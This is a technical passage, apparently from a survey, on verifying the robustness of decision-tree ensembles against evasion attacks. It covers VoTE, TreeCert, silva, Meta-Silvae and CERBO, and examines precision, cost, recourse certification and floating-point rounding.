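For rotations between 0° and 10°, they compute the image at 1,001 angles and record each pixel's lowest and highest values as an interval, which they then widen to allow for lighting. In their example, a pixel with the value 5 takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 as the image turns, so its interval is 1 to 6. If the light can change the pixel by one step in either direction, the interval becomes 0 to 7. VoTE then verifies the box formed by all the pixels' intervals.

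This box contains far more than rotated images, because a rotation has only one parameter, the angle, while the box lets 784 pixels vary independently. Suppose that one pixel brightens from 0 to 10 during the rotation while another darkens from 10 to 0. The box includes images in which both are 0 or both are 10, although no angle produces either. A counterexample from VoTE therefore lies in the box but may not be an image that a camera could record.

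Sampling the angles could make the verification unsound, because a pixel could go slightly beyond its recorded range between two samples and the box would then miss a real rotation. For images of 28 × 28 pixels and steps of 0.01°, the error should be less than one step of brightness, because even a corner pixel moves only about 0.003 pixel widths between samples. The experiments' lighting allowance of two steps darker and three brighter covers this error for rotation alone. A strict proof for rotation and lighting together would need a slightly wider box.

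Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested random forests and boosted models on MNIST digits under rotation and on handwritten letters under scaling by up to 10%. They had doubled the training data by adding randomly rotated or rescaled images, but many images that the models classified correctly still failed the stability check. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that the models perform "spectacularly poorly". The evidence does not fully support this, because an unknown number of the failures may be false alarms caused by the box.

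Splitting the range of angles would reduce the problem. Rotations from 0° to 10° can be covered by a hundred boxes, each spanning 0.1° and much smaller than a single box for the whole range. VoTE instead splits the pixels' intervals, which cannot recover the dependence between pixel values that the original box lost. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani recommend small ranges for a different reason: after a large rotation, an image may no longer match its original label.

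### TreeCert: attackers as programs

Mathematical distances make little sense for some data. A loan applicant may find it easy to work an extra hour a week but cannot become younger. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, represent an attacker with such constraints as a program and analyse it together with the decision tree. In their tool, TreeCert, the attacker has a set of rewriting rules and a budget. Each rule specifies the feature it changes, the values for which it applies, the size of the change and how much of the budget it uses. The attacker can apply the rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out.

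In their example, the budget is 10 and there are two rules:

- if x₁ is between 0 and 10, lower it by up to 1, at a cost of 5;
- if x₂ is between 5 and 10, raise it by up to 1, at a cost of 4.

The tree tests x₂ ≤ 10 and then x₁ ≤ 5, and labels the input (6, 8) as −1. Applying the first rule once produces (5, 8), which the tree labels +1, so the attack succeeds.

TreeCert translates the attacker into a program with a loop that picks a rule, applies it, subtracts its cost and either repeats or stops. It adds a counter for each rule and analyses the program with polyhedra. Let r₁ and r₂ be the number of times the attacker uses each rule. The analysis finds that, after any attack,

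- x₁ has fallen by at most r₁,
- x₂ has risen by at most r₂,
- r₁ and r₂ are at least 0, and
- 5r₁ + 4r₂ ≤ 10.

These facts hold for every starting point, so TreeCert computes them only once. For each test input, it adds the input's values and finds which leaves the altered input might reach. If all those leaves have the correct label, the input is robust. In the example, x₂ cannot exceed 10, because that would take three uses of the second rule at a total cost of 12. The leaf with x₁ ≤ 5 is still reachable, so TreeCert reports a possible attack.

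The last inequality shows the advantage of polyhedra over boxes. A box can express that x₁ may fall to 4 and that x₂ may rise to 10, but not that making both changes would cost 18.

### Where TreeCert loses precision

One source of error is widening, a standard technique for analysing loops. The analysis needs a description that remains true however often the loop runs. If the description keeps changing between rounds, widening drops the inequalities that are still changing so that the analysis terminates. In TreeCert, this can remove the budget inequality, and the attacker in the analysis could then apply the rules without a budget limit. Any proof of robustness would still be valid, but false alarms would become more likely.

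The analysis can also lose the rules' conditions. The first rule does not apply if x₁ = 11, but the four facts above still allow the analysis to lower 11 to 10. A polyhedron is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points, so it is hard for a single polyhedron to cover all starting values and still represent that a rule applies only to some of them.

Convexity also affects the counters. To reach a leaf that requires x₁ ≤ 5 and x₂ > 9 from (6, 8), the attacker must use the first rule once and the second twice. This costs 13, which exceeds the budget of 10, so the leaf is unreachable. A polyhedron that permits fractional counts would allow 1.25 uses of the second rule, which brings x₂ to 9.25 at a total cost of exactly 10. The analyser therefore raises a false alarm unless it also requires the counters to be whole numbers.

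### How precise TreeCert was

Calzavara and colleagues tested TreeCert on three tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Census), whether a house costs at least the median price (House) and whether a wine scores at least 6 out of 10 (Wine). On Census, for example, the attacker could add an hour to the working week if it was no more than 40 hours, using 10 units of its budget. To measure false alarms, they compared TreeCert with an algorithm that enumerates a representative set of attacks and gives exact answers. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest budgets, in percent.

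| Dataset | Budget | Error without attack | Exact error under attack | TreeCert's upper bound | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 20 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Census | 80 | 14 | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| House | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| House | 40 | 10 | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Wine | 20 | 24 | 30 | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| Wine | 60 | 24 | 38 | 40 | 3 | 5 |

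TreeCert reported at most 3% of robust inputs as possibly attackable (the false-positive rate). Up to 8% of the inputs it reported were in fact robust (the false-discovery rate). It overstated the error rate under attack by at most two percentage points. This last figure matters most for comparing models, while the false-discovery rate matters more for investigating individual inputs.

Enumeration quickly became impractical as the budget grew. On Census, its running time roughly tripled with each increase of 20 in the budget and exceeded 12 hours at a budget of 100. TreeCert always finished in less than an hour, but its precision is known only for budgets at which enumeration was feasible. On House, its false-discovery rate rose from 2% to 8% as the budget grew from 10 to 40.

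All these tests used single decision trees. Calzavara and colleagues propose extending TreeCert to ensembles by translating every tree and combining the predictions in the program, and they call this essentially an engineering task. It would probably also make the analysis less precise, because the analysis would have to track which leaves of different trees an input can reach together.

### The dispute over silva

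Calzavara and colleagues argue that silva cannot handle attackers like these. Its soundness theorem requires a description that covers every altered input the attacker can produce. For a distance such as L∞, this description is easy to write down. For an attacker defined by rules, the perturbation set is known only through what the rules do, and checking that a description covers it is infeasible in general. They also note that the tool itself supports only L∞ attackers.

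The criticism applies more to silva itself than to the theory behind it. Ranzato and Zanella's algorithm accepts any suitable abstract domain, and TreeCert's analysis of the attacker produces the kind of description their theorem requires. A version of silva that used polyhedra could start from that description and apply its splitting algorithm to a whole ensemble. Threshold comparisons are exact on polyhedra, so the answer would be exact for the polyhedron, but it could still be a false alarm for the real attacker, for the reasons given above.

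Even this error is avoidable for the particular rules that Calzavara and colleagues tested. Each rule depends on and changes only one feature, and costs are additive. The minimum cost of reaching a box is therefore the sum of the minimum costs of bringing each feature into its interval. In the example with x₁ ≤ 5 and x₂ > 9, this sum is 5 + 8 = 13, which is over the budget. Replacing the distance check on silva's final pieces with this calculation would give exact answers for ensembles too. An exact solver could do the same with linear constraints on whole-number counters.

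The argument for TreeCert's approach is stronger when rules interact, for instance when changing one feature reduces the budget needed to change another. The budget an attack needs can then no longer be computed one feature at a time, but the attacker can still be written as a program.

### Proving whole regions stable

The methods so far verify one input at a time, so a proof for one patient's record does not cover a patient whose measurements differ slightly. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) call a model resilient on an input if it is robust there and also stable on every input in a chosen neighbourhood. To verify this, they identify regions of the input space where the model is stable, without using any test data.

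Their analysis uses symbolic attacks, each consisting of a box of original inputs, a box of altered inputs and the cost of getting from one to the other. Suppose a tree first tests x₁ ≤ 10. Inputs that pass get the label +1 if x₂ ≤ 5 and −1 otherwise, while inputs that fail get +1 if x₂ ≤ 8 and −1 otherwise. The attacker can change one feature by up to 1. One symbolic attack covers the inputs with x₁ between 9 and 10 and x₂ between 5 and 8. The tree labels these inputs −1, but raising x₁ above 10 changes their label to +1. The analysis collects all such boxes of original inputs, and the tree is stable everywhere outside them.

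For a voting ensemble, the analysis starts with the boxes from every tree, because the majority can change only if at least one tree's vote does. It removes a symbolic attack if the ensemble gives the same label throughout both of its boxes, and splits the inconclusive ones. A user can stop at any time and treat whatever remains as possibly unstable. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the result is sound, meaning that every region the analysis marks as stable is stable.

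The analysis is not claimed to be complete, and its pairs of boxes show one reason it can be imprecise. Inputs with x₁ between 10 and 11 can move to values between 9 and 10, but an input at 10.9 can get no lower than 9.9. The two boxes do not record this limit, so the analysis treats a move from 10.9 to 9.1 as possible until it splits the boxes.

Calzavara and colleagues used the stable regions to calculate a lower bound on robustness on three datasets, against an attacker who could change one feature. The bound always equalled the exact value for single trees, and was at most 2.6 percentage points below it for ensembles of five to nine trees with depth 3.

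Resilience was sometimes much lower than robustness. One tree for breast cancer, trained to resist attacks, was robust on 94.1% of the test inputs, but the analysis proved it resilient on only 79.3% when neighbours could differ by up to 0.05 in each feature. Calzavara and colleagues also sampled random neighbours of the test inputs and verified them exactly. They found enough attackable ones to show that the true figure could not be above 79.3%, so the gap was not due to imprecision in the analysis.

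The analysis took seconds for 9 trees and about 16 minutes for 17, using 20 threads. Increasing the attacker's budget slowed it less than adding trees did. For 11 trees, the time rose from about 12 to 40 seconds as the number of features the attacker could change went from one to five. The user needs to run the analysis only once per model and attacker, and can then use the stable regions for any number of inputs.

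## What an undecided answer costs, and what an exact one takes

Suppose a user checks a forest on 1,000 test inputs. The verifier proves 780 of them robust and leaves 70 undecided. For each of the other 150, either the forest misclassifies the input or an attack succeeds. The forest's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies both correctly and robustly, is between 78% and 85%. If the same checks show that a boosted model's robust accuracy is between 80% and 82%, the user cannot tell which model is more robust.

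The user may be able to rank the models without an answer for all 70 of the forest's undecided inputs. If 41 of them are proved robust, the forest is certainly ahead, because its 821 robust inputs exceed the boosted model's maximum of 820. The forest is certainly behind if attacks succeed on 51 of them, because its maximum then falls to 799, below the boosted model's minimum of 800. But if 30 of the 70 are robust and 40 are not, the forest's exact figure is 81%, and the user also needs answers for some of the boosted model's 20 undecided inputs.

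The 84% robustness rate among the decided inputs may not hold for the 70 undecided ones, because those were the hardest for the verifier. Running an exact solver on a random sample of the 70 would give a safer estimate of how many are robust.

The size of the test set also limits precision. If a model is robust on 80% of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, the 95% confidence interval for new inputs from the same source extends about 2.5 percentage points in each direction. Deciding the last 0.5% of inputs therefore adds little to a claim about new data. It can still matter when comparing two models on the same inputs, because much of the sampling error often cancels out.

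### Attacks lower the upper bound

Suppose 100 of the 150 failures in the example are ordinary misclassifications and 50 are successful attacks. Without the attack, 120 inputs would be undecided and the interval would run from 78% to 90%. The attack lowers the upper end to 85%, but only more proofs can raise the lower end.

A stronger attack will achieve little if most of the undecided inputs are robust, and a stronger verifier will mainly waste time if most are attackable. The user does not know which is the case, so it makes sense to run the fastest attacks and verifiers first. Zhang and colleagues' attack takes 0.237 seconds per image on MNIST, and at that speed attacking the 900 correctly classified inputs would take less than four minutes. Slower methods are then needed only for the inputs that remain undecided.

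Answers for one perturbation size also carry over to others. An attack that succeeds at ε = 0.03 also succeeds at every larger ε, and a proof of robustness at ε = 0.05 also holds at every smaller ε. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos use this to search for the ε at which an attacker can overturn about 10% of a forest's correct predictions. Their algorithm stores the smallest successful change found so far for each input, and calls the solver only for inputs whose stored change is larger than the ε being tested.

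### The price of exactness depends on the question

On Chen and colleagues' HIGGS model, MILP took 68 minutes per input and the multi-level bound took 1.29 seconds. At those rates, 1,000 inputs on one machine would take 47 days with MILP and about 21 minutes with the multi-level bound.

Few users would need the full 47 days. The inputs are independent, so 47 machines could finish in a day. If faster methods leave only 70 inputs undecided, the solver needs a little over three days at the same average speed, though these inputs may well be harder than average. The 68-minute average is also for computing an exact radius. To report robustness at a fixed ε, a solver only has to determine whether any attack of that size exists, which Gerlach and colleagues describe as potentially much easier.

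An interval is often enough for a benchmark figure if the paper gives both ends and the time limit. Reporting only the proved share can lead to false comparisons, because a later paper with a better verifier could report a higher share for the same model.

Choosing between models is more demanding, because an incomplete verifier may give a higher score to the model that is easier to verify. For example, if one model is robust on 85% of the inputs and the verifier proves robustness on 75%, while another is robust on 80% and the verifier proves it on 79%, a user who ranks them by proofs alone picks the less robust model. Exact verification of a random subsample avoids this bias but adds sampling error. With 100 inputs and a robust accuracy near 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about eight percentage points each way.

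For a single decision, a verifier's average precision matters less than what happens when it gives no answer. If a person reviews every undecided case for ten minutes, 70 cases take almost 12 hours of work. An hour of computer time per case could cost less, but only works if the decision can wait. False alarms also take up time when someone investigates each one. With TreeCert, up to 8% of the reported inputs were in fact robust.

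### Verification inside a tuning loop

The time spent on exact verification adds up when the verifier has to run on every candidate model during training or tuning. If a model takes 3 seconds to train and 300 seconds to verify, 48 hours is enough to try about 570 candidates, compared with 57,600 without verification.

Gerlach and colleagues measured this for eight training methods on six datasets, including credit, malware and card-fraud data. They tuned each method for both accuracy and robustness, and checked robustness by solving Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program with SCIP. To save time during tuning, they verified each model only on the validation set, a small subsample of the data. They had tried a faster heuristic check, but its results were inconsistent.

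Models that were quick to train could still be slow to verify. On the card-fraud data, Groot, which builds forests by choosing splits that account for an attacker, trained a model in 2.5 seconds, while Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting method took 2,823 seconds. The two models were robust on 76% and 78% of the test inputs, compared with 10% for an ordinary forest. Across the datasets, Groot's forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while the boosted models took about a tenth of their training time to verify.

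A developer who compares only training times would therefore underestimate the total computing time the forests require. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from the training method and how much from model size, because tuning gave the methods different tree depths and numbers of trees.

Using a smaller model can speed up the choice of ε. When Gerlach and colleagues used a tenth of the trees, the search became 10 to more than 1,000 times faster, and the number of trees had little effect on the result once there were enough of them. The trees had to be about as deep as those in the final model, because deeper forests were often vulnerable to smaller changes. The final model's robustness still has to be checked separately.

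### Meta-Silvae: an exact verifier for each candidate tree

Some training methods use a verifier to choose the splits themselves. Ranzato and Zanella (2021), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, present Meta-Silvae, a genetic algorithm that breeds a population of decision trees. It scores each tree with

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × stability,

where silva computes the share of training inputs on which the tree is stable.

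Each tree in the population starts as a single leaf. In each round, the algorithm keeps the best tree unchanged and picks pairs of parents with probabilities proportional to their scores. It replaces a random subtree of one parent with a subtree of the other and deletes any unreachable branches. It may then mutate the new tree by pruning a branch or by turning a leaf into a split. To choose that split, it tries several candidates and runs silva on the whole tree for each.

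Checking only the new branch would not be enough, because even if it gives the same label to every altered input that reaches it, the attacker can move other altered inputs into a different branch with another label. These repeated checks are slow, so a setting limits how many candidate splits the algorithm evaluates at once and postpones the rest to later rounds.

The checks are practical because silva verifies one tree at a time. Exact verification of a single tree against an L∞ attacker takes time proportional to the tree's size, so an incomplete verifier offers little advantage. Meta-Silvae builds a forest by training trees separately and combining their votes, without optimising the stability of the forest as a whole. Even so, training took up to an hour per tree on Fashion-MNIST, or about 50 hours of computation for 50 trees.

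On 11 datasets, the average share of stable test inputs rose from 19.8% for ordinary forests to 74.0% for Meta-Silvae's models, while average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.9%. Nine of Meta-Silvae's 11 models were single trees. The table compares Meta-Silvae's accuracy and robustness, in percent, with those of Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting, which trains on the summed bound instead of exact answers.

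| Dataset | Accuracy: bound-trained | Accuracy: Meta-Silvae | Robust: bound-trained | Robust: Meta-Silvae | Leaves: bound-trained | Leaves: Meta-Silvae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.3 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 89.1 | 80 | 4 |
| cod-rna | 93.1 | 95.6 | 78.7 | 88.3 | 913 | 85 |
| Diabetes | 72.7 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 59.1 | 79 | 83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.8 | 86.4 | 76.8 | 44.8 | 97,279 | 119,986 |
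| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 99.8 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 3,258 | 30 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 88.1 | 3,777 | 76 |

The models trained on the incomplete bound are more robust on five of the six datasets, so good robust training does not require an exact verifier. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of exactness, because Meta-Silvae's score gives accuracy nine times the weight of stability and most Meta-Silvae models are single small trees. The two methods tie on average on that score.

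The random seed used in training can also affect stability more than the verifier's precision affects the measurement. Ranzato and Zanella repeated the training 1,000 times per dataset with different seeds. Stability was typically within 5% of the median, but on a radar dataset, half of the trees were stable on at least 65% of the inputs and some on less than 30%. Removing a two-point uncertainty from one trained model would do little to show which training method is better.

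*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) reuses the same algorithm for individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. Individual fairness is the same as stability if the perturbation set contains everyone similar to a given person. The method combines boxes with a description designed for categories, so that exactly one feature in a group equals 1 in each altered input.

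### CERBO: proving that a rejection can be reversed

A rejected loan applicant may want the prediction to change, and has recourse if some feasible change to their data would lead to approval. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) trains boosted models to offer recourse more often and certifies it for individual people.

Such a certificate shows that at least one permitted change reverses the prediction, whereas a robustness proof shows that none does. In robustness terms, CERBO's certificate is a successful attack on the rejection, and anyone can check it by running the model on the changed data. The certifier is sound because every change it returns reverses the rejection and stays within the budget, but it is incomplete because recourse may still exist when it finds none.

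The certifier goes through the trees in order, keeping a box and a running total called the credit. At each tree, it considers the sides of the root's split that the applicant can still reach within budget and picks the one whose lowest reachable leaf value is highest. It then shrinks the box to that side and adds this value to the credit. Every point within budget in the final box scores at least as high as the credit, so a positive credit proves that the lowest-cost move into the box leads to approval.

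This takes little time because the certifier does not backtrack, but it can miss a solution. Suppose that two trees both return −1 for a rejected applicant with a budget of 1. Raising x₁ past a threshold uses 0.6 of the budget and lifts the first tree's output to 1. Raising x₂ past a threshold uses 0.7 and lifts the second tree's output to 3. The certifier raises x₁ first, which leaves too little budget to raise x₂. The outputs then sum to 1 − 1 = 0, which is too low for approval. Raising x₂ instead would have given −1 + 3 = 2.

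The certifier took a median of 0.6 to 1.9 milliseconds per person, except on a dataset with 51 features, where it took about 10. An exact mixed-integer program took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds. On models CERBO trained, the exact program found recourse for 79% of rejected people and the certifier proved it for 57%, so the certifier missed about 28% of the people who had recourse.

A heuristic search over leaf regions did much better, finding a working change for 77% of rejected people, usually in 2.2 to 7.0 milliseconds. It is clearly the better tool for single decisions, and Hossain and colleagues say the certifier does not replace it. The gap was also wide on ordinary XGBoost and LightGBM models, where the search found recourse for 9% to 73% of rejected people across the experiments, while the certifier proved it for 0.1% to 23%.

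For 1,000 rejected applicants, these rates imply that the search would find an affordable change for 770 and leave 230 without an answer. Telling all 230 that no affordable change exists would be wrong for about 20 of them. The certifier alone would leave 430 without an answer, of whom 220 have recourse. Running the exact program on the search's 230 failures would take at most about 16 minutes at the measured speeds. It would find changes for the roughly 20 people the search missed and prove that the other 210 have no recourse, which also proves that their rejections are stable. All these answers depend on the assumed costs. If those are wrong, applicants may be unable to make a change that was counted as affordable.

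The certifier is more useful during training. After each new tree, CERBO computes the certified share of rejected people in the training data, and if that share is below the requested rate, it gives recourse more weight in later trees. Running the exact program for 32,000 people after each of 100 trees would take about a month at 0.9 seconds per person, although the early ensembles are smaller and should take less time. CERBO's whole training run on a dataset of that size took 201 seconds, compared with 156 seconds for RABIT, an earlier method for training with recourse.

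Missed cases also affect which model an operator can deploy. Hossain and colleagues simulated an operator who promises a minimum recourse rate and picks the most accurate model that meets it. With the heuristic search as evidence, CERBO could promise a 70% rate in 11 of 12 settings, with a median accuracy loss of 0.17 percentage points. With the certifier, it could do so in 9 settings, with a median loss of 0.33 points. The medians cover somewhat different settings, but they suggest that weaker evidence leads the operator to give up more accuracy than necessary.

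To extend the promise from a sample to new people, the operator counts every undecided person as having no recourse and calculates a lower confidence bound. The same method works for robustness. If the 1,000 test inputs in the first example are a random sample, the 780 proofs show with 95% confidence that the forest is robust on at least about 75.7% of new inputs, whether or not it is robust on the 70 undecided test inputs.

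### What "exact" covers in running software

Completeness theorems for tree ensembles assume that thresholds and leaf values are real numbers. Software rounds them, so an answer that is exact for the mathematical model may be wrong for the program.

Rounding can change a sum even when every leaf value has few digits. Suppose four trees return 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.6, and the model predicts the positive class if the total is above 0. The exact total is 0, so the prediction is negative. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding in this order gives about 10⁻¹⁶, so the prediction is positive. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first, then 0.1 and −0.6, gives exactly 0. Two programs that read the same model file can therefore predict different classes for the same input if they add the leaf values in different orders.

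The edges of the perturbation set have a similar problem. If x = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the largest permitted value is 0.3, so an attacker cannot push x past the threshold in the test x ≤ 0.3. But in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so a verifier could wrongly report that the leaf on the other side is reachable. Rounding the edge down could instead exclude a real attack.

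These errors are usually tiny, but some perturbations are tiny too. Gerlach and colleagues stopped their search for ε at a precision of about 10⁻⁶ because of limited numerical accuracy. On the card-fraud data, the search returned an average ε of 0.000152. Kantchelian and colleagues used a safety margin of 10⁻⁴ at thresholds, which would be about two thirds of that average.

A verifier also needs a rule for ties. The tool silva counts a new tie for the top score as an instability, but deployed software normally returns a single label. If that software breaks ties in favour of the original label, silva may report an instability that no user would see. Forests that vote with an even number of trees are especially prone to ties between two classes.

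Verifying a converted copy of the model adds a further risk, because the conversion may be faulty. Hossain and colleagues converted XGBoost and LightGBM models to CERBO's format and found that the decisions matched those of the original libraries on every test point. In all 120 runs, every change the certifier proposed also worked in the original model. This is good evidence for recourse, where each certificate concerns one specific input. A robustness proof covers far too many inputs to check this way, so comparing decisions on test points can reveal a faulty conversion but cannot rule one out.

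Hossain and colleagues also report that RABIT's released code became numerically unstable when recourse was given a high weight, and that 11 of the models it produced contained leaf values that were not finite numbers. The usual theorems do not apply to such models, so a verifier should reject them before starting its analysis.

One remedy for rounded sums is to require a safety margin. When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. With 1,000 trees and leaf values no larger than 0.1, this bound is about 0.006. A proof that the total always exceeds 0.006 is therefore valid for any order of addition. But robust inputs whose lowest total is between 0 and 0.006 become undecided, so the verifier is no longer quite complete.

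Splitting the perturbation set could recover those cases. Within a final piece, all inputs reach the same leaf of each tree, so the program performs the same additions and returns the same label for all of them. VoTE or silva could run the deployed model on one input from each final piece and use its answer, which would include the program's own rounding and tie-breaking. The software must be able to store that input exactly, and the verifier can drop any piece that contains no such input. The verifier would still have to compare inputs with thresholds in the same precision as the program.
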